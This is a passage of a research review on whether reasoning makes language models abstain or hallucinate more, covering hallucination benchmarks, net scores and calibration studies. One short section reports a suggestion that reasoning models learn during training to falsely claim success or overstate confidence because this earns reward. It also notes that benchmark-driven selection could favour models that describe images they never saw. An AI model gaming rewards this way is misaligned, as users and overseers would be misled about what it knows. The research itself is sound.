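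Questions are labelled "answerable" if the old wiki pages contain the answer, but a model working from memory may never have learned it. Average accuracy on these questions without documents was only 24.3%, so many of the abstentions were appropriate, and a higher attempt rate isn't necessarily an improvement. With thinking on, Qwen3 30B attempted 12 percentage points more of the answerable questions, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points, so most of its extra attempts must have been wrong.

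Recall did not fall for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, but it had little room to fall because they hardly ever abstained when answering from memory, with or without thinking. Qwen3 8B is a better counterexample because its recall was 23% without thinking and only slightly lower with it.

The count of 8 out of 13 also gives a lot of weight to Qwen3, which supplies six of the 13 models. Three more are from Qwen3.5, and the other four come from three other families. Models in one family share training data and methods, so the count is closer to evidence about five families than about 13 independent models. The Qwen3.5 figures are also weaker because Thakur and colleagues left out any question on which a model used up its 16,000 tokens without answering. For Qwen3.5 35B, this left only 129 of the 300 unanswerable questions. It is hard to say how to count the excluded cases, because the model neither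 made up an answer nor told the user that the answer was unavailable.

### Denial in place of doubt

These figures follow the strict rule, which does not count premise denials as abstentions. Most of the change from thinking was a shift between abstentions and premise denials.

In the copper horse armor example, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B both had search results listing leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma doubted that a copper version exists, while Qwen denied it. The list supports doubt but not denial, because it could be out of date. The example illustrates these two kinds of response, but it doesn't show that thinking caused the denial, because the responses came from different models.

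Thakur and colleagues paired the responses that each of 13 models gave to the same unanswerable question with thinking off and on. Of the 3,404 pairs without documents, 372 changed from an abstention with thinking off to a denial with thinking on, while 51 changed the other way. The shift toward denial was significant for 9 models, and no model showed a significant shift in the opposite direction.

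Thinking also turned 309 abstentions into direct answers and 132 direct answers into abstentions. The shift towards denial accounts for nearly two thirds of the net loss of abstentions.

This explains why the average loss became a rise of 1.9 points under the lenient rule, which counts denials as abstentions. Every response in this test is labelled as an abstention, a denial or an answer, so the rise means that direct answers to unanswerable questions became slightly rarer with thinking on.

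In this test, thinking made most models less likely to say that they did not know, but it did not, on average, make them more likely to supply the missing value. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which 65 abstentions turned into direct answers and only one answer turned into an abstention. The label "denial" also covers responses that go on to invent something, like the 0 armor points, so the lenient rule makes the models look somewhat better than they are.

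How much a denial matters depends on who receives it. A player holding copper horse armor knows it exists and will see that the model is out of date. But Thakur and colleagues point out that an AI agent acting on the answer may not notice. A denial is also worse than "I don't know" for anyone asking whether a law or a drug exists, because it discourages them from looking further.

Some responses fit both the abstention and denial labels, because they begin with the requested sentence about not knowing and then deny that the item exists. The main judge was told to label these as denials. Two other judge models agreed with it on 92.8% and 86.8% of responses, and most of the disagreements were about these mixed responses, which the other judges often labeled as abstentions. Three human annotators agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).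 A judge that labeled more of the mixed responses as abstentions would probably find a smaller effect of thinking.

Thinking could produce denials by giving the model room to search its memory for copper horse armor. It would recall several other kinds but not this one, and the more it listed, the more likely it may be to conclude that copper horse armor doesn't exist. Nobody has tested this explanation. The prompt also didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's training data. Adding that sentence would be an easy experiment, and if it turned most of the denials back into abstentions, the problem would be much easier to fix than a general tendency not to abstain.

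### With documents to read

In a second condition, a search program found the five passages in the old pages that best matched the question and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Retrieval raised average recall over the 40 combinations of model and thinking setting from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the increase was significant in 38 of them. It also raised the attempt rate on answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%, so the models were not just becoming more cautious. Passages that cover a topic but omit the item in question seem to be a clearer sign of missing knowledge than anything in the model's own memory.

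The effect of thinking depended on the model family. On average, recall rose 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell 11.6 points in the other seven. Over all 13, the average change was −0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

With thinking on, Qwen3 8B's abstention recall rose from 35% to 63%. The gain looks real. The model's attempt rate fell by less than a point, so it was not raising recall by declining answerable questions. Of its direct answers, 69 became abstentions, while only 4 abstentions became direct answers. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 64.4% to 68.5%. These results fit the optimistic view of reasoning, in which a model that reads the passages more carefully notices that none of them mentions the item.

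In the other direction, Gemma 4 31B lost 18 points of recall and Qwen3.5 27B lost 20, though both attempted nearly all the answerable questions with or without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 14 points, but it would be hard to argue that it was better with thinking off. Without thinking, it declined a fifth of the answerable questions, sometimes when the answer was in the context. Asked which mob would scare off a cave spider, it responded that the context did not contain the answer, although the first passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos. With thinking on, it attempted 17 percentage points more of the answerable questions, and its accuracy rose by 13 points.

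Thinking changed abstention in opposite directions in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which come from the same developer. Its effect must therefore depend on what a model learned to do with the extra tokens, not just on generating them. The Qwen3 models lost 18 points on average without documents but gained 11.6 with them, plausibly because thinking helps when there is something to check. A model can check whether a passage mentions copper horse armor, but it has no obvious point at which to stop searching its memory.

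Models still gave denials when they had documents. Thinking turned 315 abstentions into denials and 133 denials into abstentions. For several Qwen3 models, the abstentions gained from withdrawn answers outnumbered those lost to denials.

Thakur and colleagues also tested another way to increase effort with the same weights, which was to let models keep searching. After reading the first five passages, the model judged whether they were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds. Average recall fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, with significant drops in 30 of the 40 combinations and no significant increases. Accuracy on answerable questions changed little, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

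In one failure, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature with twelve archetypes that was added after the cut-off. Answering from memory, the model made up three. Given five passages, it correctly said that they did not contain the answer. After searching further, it found a page about the Magma Cube, decided that this was the same creature under another name, and listed three sizes.

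A model that searches more also gets more text, writes new queries and answers an extra prompt about whether its material is sufficient to answer the question. More text alone seems to cause some of the harm. In 11 models tested without iterative search, raising the number of passages from five to ten lowered average recall from 56.8% to 51.7%. The result therefore can't be attributed to the extra deliberation, but it suggests that added effort gives a model more chances to find something that resembles an answer.

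### Medical exams and household robots

Two smaller comparisons come from quite different settings. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) took 1,007 multiple-choice medical questions from the MedQA set of licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection. The researchers added an option to abstain at a random position among the answers. In another version, they also had GPT-4.1 mini remove the most informative fact from each question. This is close to the case of the dog without a weight, because the missing fact is about the patient, and medical knowledge cannot supply it.

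Switching thinking on in Qwen models reduced the abstention rate on both question sets. Machcha and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, with slight gains in accuracy. The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which a model picks the abstain option, so it is not the same as recall. A lower rate is an improvement on the complete questions, where abstaining is a mistake. It suggests harm only on the questions with a fact removed, though human annotators thought abstention was appropriate in only 38 of 49 of these cases.

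The Qwen models also abstained in only 5 of those 38 cases, a recall of 13%, so there was little abstention to reduce. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it stated that exactly one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort.

The same experiment tested another way of lengthening reasoning without changing the weights, asking models to explain their reasoning step by step. This hardly affected abstention. But the prompt also said that the models only needed to output the option, so it is unclear how much reasoning they wrote, and I would not rely much on the null result.

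For the second comparison, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about video recorded by a camera moving through a home. The paper paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that call for abstention. Some of the latter are underdetermined in the strict sense, such as what is on the white cabinet when several white cabinets are visible. Others are about things the video can't show, such as the contents of a closed box.

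For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall was 44.1% without thinking and 43.1% with it, while precision stayed near 91%. On a test of this size, a one-point difference could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues refer to "thinking" prompts, so it is unclear whether they changed a setting or asked the model to reason.

The reported drops are larger for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images. The 8B model fell from 33.9% to 27.0% and the 32B model from 31.3% to 21.7%, while the 4B model lost less than a point and the 2B model gained two. The models in each pair are named Instruct and Thinking, which suggests that they were trained separately. If so, the results are evidence about reasoning training, and they fit the losses that Kirichenko and colleagues found in their two pairs. They don't show what happens when one model thinks for longer.

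The table lists the comparisons that do keep the weights fixed, or appear to.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Effect of more thinking on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | s1.1 32B | Limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens | Lower on UMWP, no improvement on GSM8K |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Same limits | Generally lower on GPQA and MMLU |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | o1 | Low, medium and high effort | Mixed |
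| Thakur and colleagues | 13 switchable models | Thinking off or on, from memory | Lower for 8, higher for none; with denials counted, lower for 3 and higher for 5 |
| Thakur and colleagues | 6 Qwen3 models | Thinking off or on, with documents | Higher by 11.6 points on average |
| Thakur and colleagues | 7 other models | Thinking off or on, with documents | Lower by 11.6 points on average |
| Machcha and colleagues | Qwen models | Thinking off or on, medical exams | Slightly lower, including on answerable questions |
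| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Without or with thinking, household video | Lower by 1 point, possibly chance |

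## Do reasoning models invent more facts than other models?

Some reasoning models invent more facts than other models, but the rate varies so much among them that reasoning alone can't be the explanation. Concern grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which gave false answers more often than the earlier o1 on the company's own test of facts about people. By October 2026, two Google models running at high effort invented facts least often on an independent test.

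Most questions in these tests are not underdetermined. They have answers that the model may not know, so they still show whether it abstains when it lacks information.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

OpenAI (2025) published the results in the models' system card, a safety report that accompanies a release. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA contains about 4,000 questions with short factual answers.

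| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is smaller and has less world knowledge. That doesn't explain o3, which answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1 but also more incorrectly. OpenAI reported that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said the cause needed more research.

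In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has high confidence in its answers to 50, and 45 of those answers are right. Its answers to the other 50 are guesses, of which 30% are right. If it gives only its high-confidence answers, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Answering everything raises its accuracy across all 100 questions by 15 points but produces eight times as many false answers, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

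The real figures look a lot like this. OpenAI doesn't give the denominators, so the calculations here assume that both rates are percentages of all the questions. On that assumption, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of PersonQA questions, o4-mini to 16% and o3 to 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On SimpleQA, o1 already answered 91% of the questions, so o3 had little room to answer more, which would explain why OpenAI found the effect minor there.

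If so, the main change from o1 to o3 was that o3 abstained less often. The totals can't confirm this, because o3 may also have given wrong answers to some questions that o1 got right. Comparing the two models question by question would settle it.

OpenAI's table includes only reasoning models, o1 among them, so it provides no evidence that reasoning models invent more facts than ordinary models do.

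### Describing images that aren't there

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a later test that comes much closer to an underdetermined question. OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and removed all the images from the prompts. A question about the height of a bar has no answer without the chart, just as the question about the dog's dose has no answer without her weight. The o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

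OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn during training to claim success falsely or overstate their confidence, because this can earn a high reward. But GPT-5 mostly avoided this failure in these tests while reasoning, so a developer can evidently train a reasoning model that avoids it most of the time. GPT-5 also outperformed o3 on several kinds of task with 50–80% fewer output tokens. Shorter reasoning may therefore have helped it avoid the failure, though OpenAI had also worked specifically on making the model admit when it could not do a task.

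A later study suggests that the 9% may not generalise far. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude 4.5 models described absent images in more than 60% of cases, and in 90–100% with prompts typical of benchmark tests. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Their questions differed from OpenAI's, and small changes in wording may matter a great deal. A model may also have learned to detect a missing chart but not a missing X-ray.

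The same researchers gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images, either with no hint that an image was missing or with an instruction to guess. The model scored higher in the first case, when it behaved as though it had seen an image. A developer who chose between versions of a model by benchmark score could therefore favour the one that invents images.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview separates factual hallucinations from hallucinations about the input. According to a third-party summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview did better than every other Claude model tested on nearly all the card's honesty measures.

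OpenAI also measured GPT-5 on requests like those ChatGPT users send, with web search available. With thinking, its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain one. These percentages have different baselines, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5 makes fewer errors with thinking than without it.

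### Twelve reasoning models and their relatives

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues asked why DeepSeek-R1 had improved on SimpleQA while o3 had hallucinated more than o1. They suspected that the training method mattered. Some developers train a model to imitate long chains of thought and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while others use only one of these steps.

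The researchers compared 12 reasoning models with related non-reasoning models, all answering from memory, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of factual questions. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RLVR | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RLVR only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
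| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it. The pairs are too uneven to support this:

- **DeepSeek-R1** gained 4.7 points on SimpleQA, but the comparison was with the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, because the base model was too expensive to run.
- **Qwen3-32B** was compared with itself, with thinking turned off, so its gains of 0.9 and 4.0 points are evidence about thinking mode.
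- **GLM-4-Z1-9B** had no published base model, so an instruction-tuned model took its place.
- **GLM-4-Z1-32B** is the only one of the four that they compared with its base model. It gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

The favorable evidence for the full training sequence therefore comes from one clean comparison between two models, and the gains were modest. The group trained only by imitation includes the 70B DeepSeek model that abstained less than its parent in AbstentionBench. That model lost 5.0 points on SimpleQA and gained 1.1 on TriviaQA.

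A more basic problem is that these figures measure accuracy, which treats "I don't know" and a false answer alike. The gain for DeepSeek-R1 could have come with more false answers, as o3's gain did. Some of the losses also have little to do with inventing facts. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero, an RLVR-only model, repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit, without ever answering. The study counted this as a hallucination.

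A judge model found such repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It also looked for final answers that contradicted the reasoning. For example, when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model leaned towards Freddie Keppard, which matched the answer key, but then answered Fred Hager. These contradictions appeared in fewer than 5% of wrong answers from each of the three models examined. Most wrong answers had neither pattern, although Yao and colleagues call both important causes of hallucination.

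The paper also measures calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 and 0.073 in two imitation-only models. These results fit the researchers' account, but only one model represents the full sequence.

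The paper also reports that models trained with only one method had lost internal information about whether their answers would be correct. The researchers tested this by training a small classifier to predict correctness from each model's internal state. But nine of the ten classifier accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, and one of them is 15.5%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no prediction. This looks like a mistake in the table, so the result is best ignored until someone repeats it.

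*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination on three benchmarks after training with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long chains of thought. On one of them, TruthfulQA, the hallucination rate was the share of answers that a judge model labelled untruthful. This measures invention more closely than accuracy does.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) described the effect of complete training sequences as still under debate. More pairs of this kind probably won't settle the debate, because they don't isolate reasoning, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out.

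### A test that penalises wrong guesses

A test that counts only correct answers would have ranked o3 above o1 without showing that o3 also gave more false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures correct and false answers separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, published it. The original version, described on the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

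The main result is a net score between −100 and 100. A correct answer raises it, a wrong one lowers it and an abstention leaves it unchanged:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate has a smaller denominator, because it leaves out everything the model got right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

For example, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, at an effort setting called xhigh, answered 57% of the questions correctly. A blog post, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), cites its hallucination rate as 86%. Of every 100 questions, then, it answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly (86% of the remaining 43). This gives a net score of 57 − 37 = 20. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports the same score.

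These formulas change the picture of the 2025 models. If OpenAI's PersonQA figures are percentages of all questions, the results are:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Wrong answers, share of responses that were not correct | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

o3 hallucinated slightly more than o4-mini by the AA-Omniscience definition. It got more questions right, but was slightly less likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer. o3's net score is also below that of the older o1, so o1 was the better choice for these questions if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

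The hallucination rate can also mislead, because it only measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 50%. Another with 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions has a rate of 67%, although it gives fewer wrong answers. A user who wants to know how often a model will be wrong also needs its accuracy.

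In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. These were the top three on each measure, with the effort setting in brackets:

| | Version 1, September 2026 or later | Version 1.1, October 2026 or later |
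|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 43 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 |
| | GPT-6 Astra (xhigh), 43 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 67% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 66% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% |
| | Claude Fable 5 (max), 65% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
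| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |
| | G9v3-3B, 12% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% |
| | G9v3-39A5B, 13% | Command A+, 14% |

The version 1.1 standings predate Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on November 18.

MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that doesn't reason at length, had the lowest hallucination rate in version 1, at 1%. It could have reached that rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because it also had the highest net score. Its two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest.

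Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. It gave roughly 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini. The difference between o1 and o3 was similar, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini were both leading models of the same period.

The Claude figures also need caution because "fallback" in their labels means that another model answers some of the questions. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions.

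### Little difference between the highest effort settings

For a few models, Artificial Analysis lists results at two effort settings, with "xhigh" and "max" above "high". These come closer to isolating the reasoning budget than a comparison of different models does:

| Model and test version | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, version 1 | high: 56% correct | xhigh: 57% correct |
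| GPT-6 Astra, version 1 | high: net score 44 | xhigh: net score 43 |
| Claude Opus 5, version 1 | xhigh: 60% correct, net score 35 | max: 61% correct, net score 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1 | xhigh: 66% correct | max: 67% correct |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | xhigh: 67% correct | max: 68% correct |

Accuracy rose by about a point each time, and the net score fell slightly for one model and rose slightly for another. Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Opus 5 imply that wrong answers fell from about 25% of all questions to 24%, which could be rounding. Extra thinking at this level seems to have very little effect on factual recall.

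That isn't surprising, because a model that already thinks for a long time has probably recalled what it can about a short factual question. The large changes in the Minecraft test came from switching thinking on, but these comparisons start with models that already think at length. They don't show what happens between no thinking and a moderate amount.

### Does the 2025 pattern still hold?

The pattern seen in o3 recurs in some new models but not others, most clearly in Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its net score on version 1 was 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%. It answered more often when uncertain, and the additional correct answers outweighed the additional mistakes.

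By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models at max effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. More knowledge can't account for a drop of that size, because the rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. Astra must abstain more often than Sol on those questions.

Google's change was larger. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on version 1. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on version 1.1. Version 1.1 dropped easy questions, but that mostly removes correct answers, which don't count towards the rate, so it could hardly explain a fall of 77 points.

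Net scores have also improved across the field. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was 4.8. By the time GPT-6 Astra was added to the table, the best net score on the same version had reached 44. But some leading models still abstain on most of what they don't know, while others usually guess. Since they all reason at length, the difference must come from something else in how their developers trained or configured them.

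The hallucination rates that developers report for their own models can look far lower than these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI also changed the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It described the changes as fixes to make the figures its best estimate of performance.

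Even the higher of those figures is a small fraction of the 51% and 92% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same models. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions and denominator. OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web search to find factual errors in the responses. Most such prompts are presumably easier than expert-level questions about law or medicine. If OpenAI measured Sol in a similar way, both of Sol's results could be accurate, because Sol might seldom lack the answer in everyday use but nearly always give one anyway when it does.

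## Does reasoning ever make a model better at judging its own uncertainty?

Reasoning can make a model better at judging its own uncertainty, at least when the question has an answer. In several experiments, researchers found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, and that longer thinking can help separate right answers from wrong ones. But in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers either asked for the model's confidence or applied their own rule to decide when it should abstain. A model could do well on such a test and still answer an unanswerable question when left to decide for itself whether to abstain.

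There is good reason to expect reasoning to help a model judge its own uncertainty. A model that answers immediately has nothing to check its answer against, but one that works through the problem can try a second method, put the result back into the original equation, or look for another answer that fits equally well. Each check gives it evidence about whether the answer is right.

In one example from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked a distilled Qwen model which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. They interrupted its reasoning at many points to get an answer and a confidence level. The model answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled more about his council, fell when it considered Pericles, and recovered once it had ruled Pericles out.

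### Calibration and selective answering

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

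| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.10 |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

A model can have a perfect ECE and still be no help in deciding which answers to trust, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. If the model in the table gave 64% confidence to every answer, matching its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero. So most studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.5, the same as chance, if it always gave 64%.

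For abstention, this ability to rank answers matters most. In selective answering, a system gives only the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains on the rest. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the table answers 60 questions and gets 48 right and 12 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 64% to 80%, but it also withholds 16 right answers. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, its score rises from 64 − 36 = 28 to 48 − 12 = 36.

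The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c*, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive when *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50% for *c* = 1 and about 95% for *c* = 20.

### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. They prompted every model to reason about the question, then reason about its confidence, and finally choose one of ten confidence levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

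The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The count appears to be 32 in the full tables, because one distilled model had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on a set of mathematics questions.

Higher accuracy does not explain the gains. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, these three reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly than their ordinary counterparts but had better ECE and AUROC. The table lists the ordinary model's figures first, then the reasoning model's. In the last two columns, the models could write any probability instead of choosing a level.

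| Models | Accuracy | ECE, ten levels | AUROC, ten levels | ECE, any number | AUROC, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

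When the models could write any number as their confidence, ECE got slightly worse in one pair and much worse in another. Whether reasoning models are better calibrated therefore depends partly on how they report their confidence. AUROC improved in all three pairs under both formats, so the improvement in ranking looks more robust than the improvement in calibration.

Qwen3-32B lets users turn thinking on or off, so the effect of thinking can be tested without changing the model's weights. In the main results, its figures with thinking on are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. The figures from a separate run, in which models chose a verbal label with no probability attached, are not duplicates. In that run, turning thinking on cut ECE on NonambigQA from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710.

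To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the distilled Qwen model's chains of thought, then asked the Qwen model again for its answer and confidence. Cutting every detour, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, raised expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the chain of thought entirely raised it to 0.150. The model apparently got its evidence that it might be wrong from the detours.

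Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident, raising ECE to 0.109, but also made it better at ranking its answers, raising AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that particular phrases in the reasoning raised confidence too far and that suppressing them improved calibration. A model's stated confidence seems to depend heavily on how its reasoning reads. This is a worry for underdetermined questions, because if a model assumes that the dog weighs 10 kg and multiplies correctly, its reasoning still reads as sound.

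Non-reasoning models could get some of the same benefit without further training. Putting three examples of long, exploratory reasoning in the prompt cut GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding "Wait" to make reasoning models continue after they had tried to stop did not reliably improve their calibration further.

### A threshold applied from outside

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested whether a larger reasoning budget helps with selective answering. They gave DeepSeek's distilled R1-32B and the s1-32B model 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait", and at the limit they forced it to answer. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the tokens of its three-digit answer, and withheld any answer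 with confidence below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

At a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the thinking budget. At 0.95, they answered few problems on small budgets and more on large ones. Accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell as the budget grew, because answers to harder problems began to pass the threshold. R1-32B found more correct answers with more thinking, and its average confidence in them still rose.

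Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does. The 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores. With it, R1-32B scored well above s1-32B at large budgets, although the two were about equal when they had to answer every question.

The test had only 30 problems, so one answer shifts the accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the details could easily change in a larger test. Some of the effect may also come from cutting models off before they finished, as in AbstentionBench's test of reasoning limits. The threshold would then detect unfinished work as much as doubt about a finished answer.

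There is a further problem with using the probability of the answer tokens. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that process images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They measured how well each kind of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 64% to 70% or more, and the scores changed as follows:

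| Measure of confidence | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The model's reasoning usually states the answer before the model writes its final answer, so the answer tokens are easy to predict whether they are right or wrong. Welch and colleagues checked this by masking the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. On another set of questions, this raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

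*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found an even worse result in the thinking mode of a vision-language model, where uncertainty over the answer tokens was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.492). A filter based on the chain of thought raised accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% while keeping 62.7% of the questions. But the non-thinking model reached 96.7% with the same share of questions kept, using only its answer tokens.

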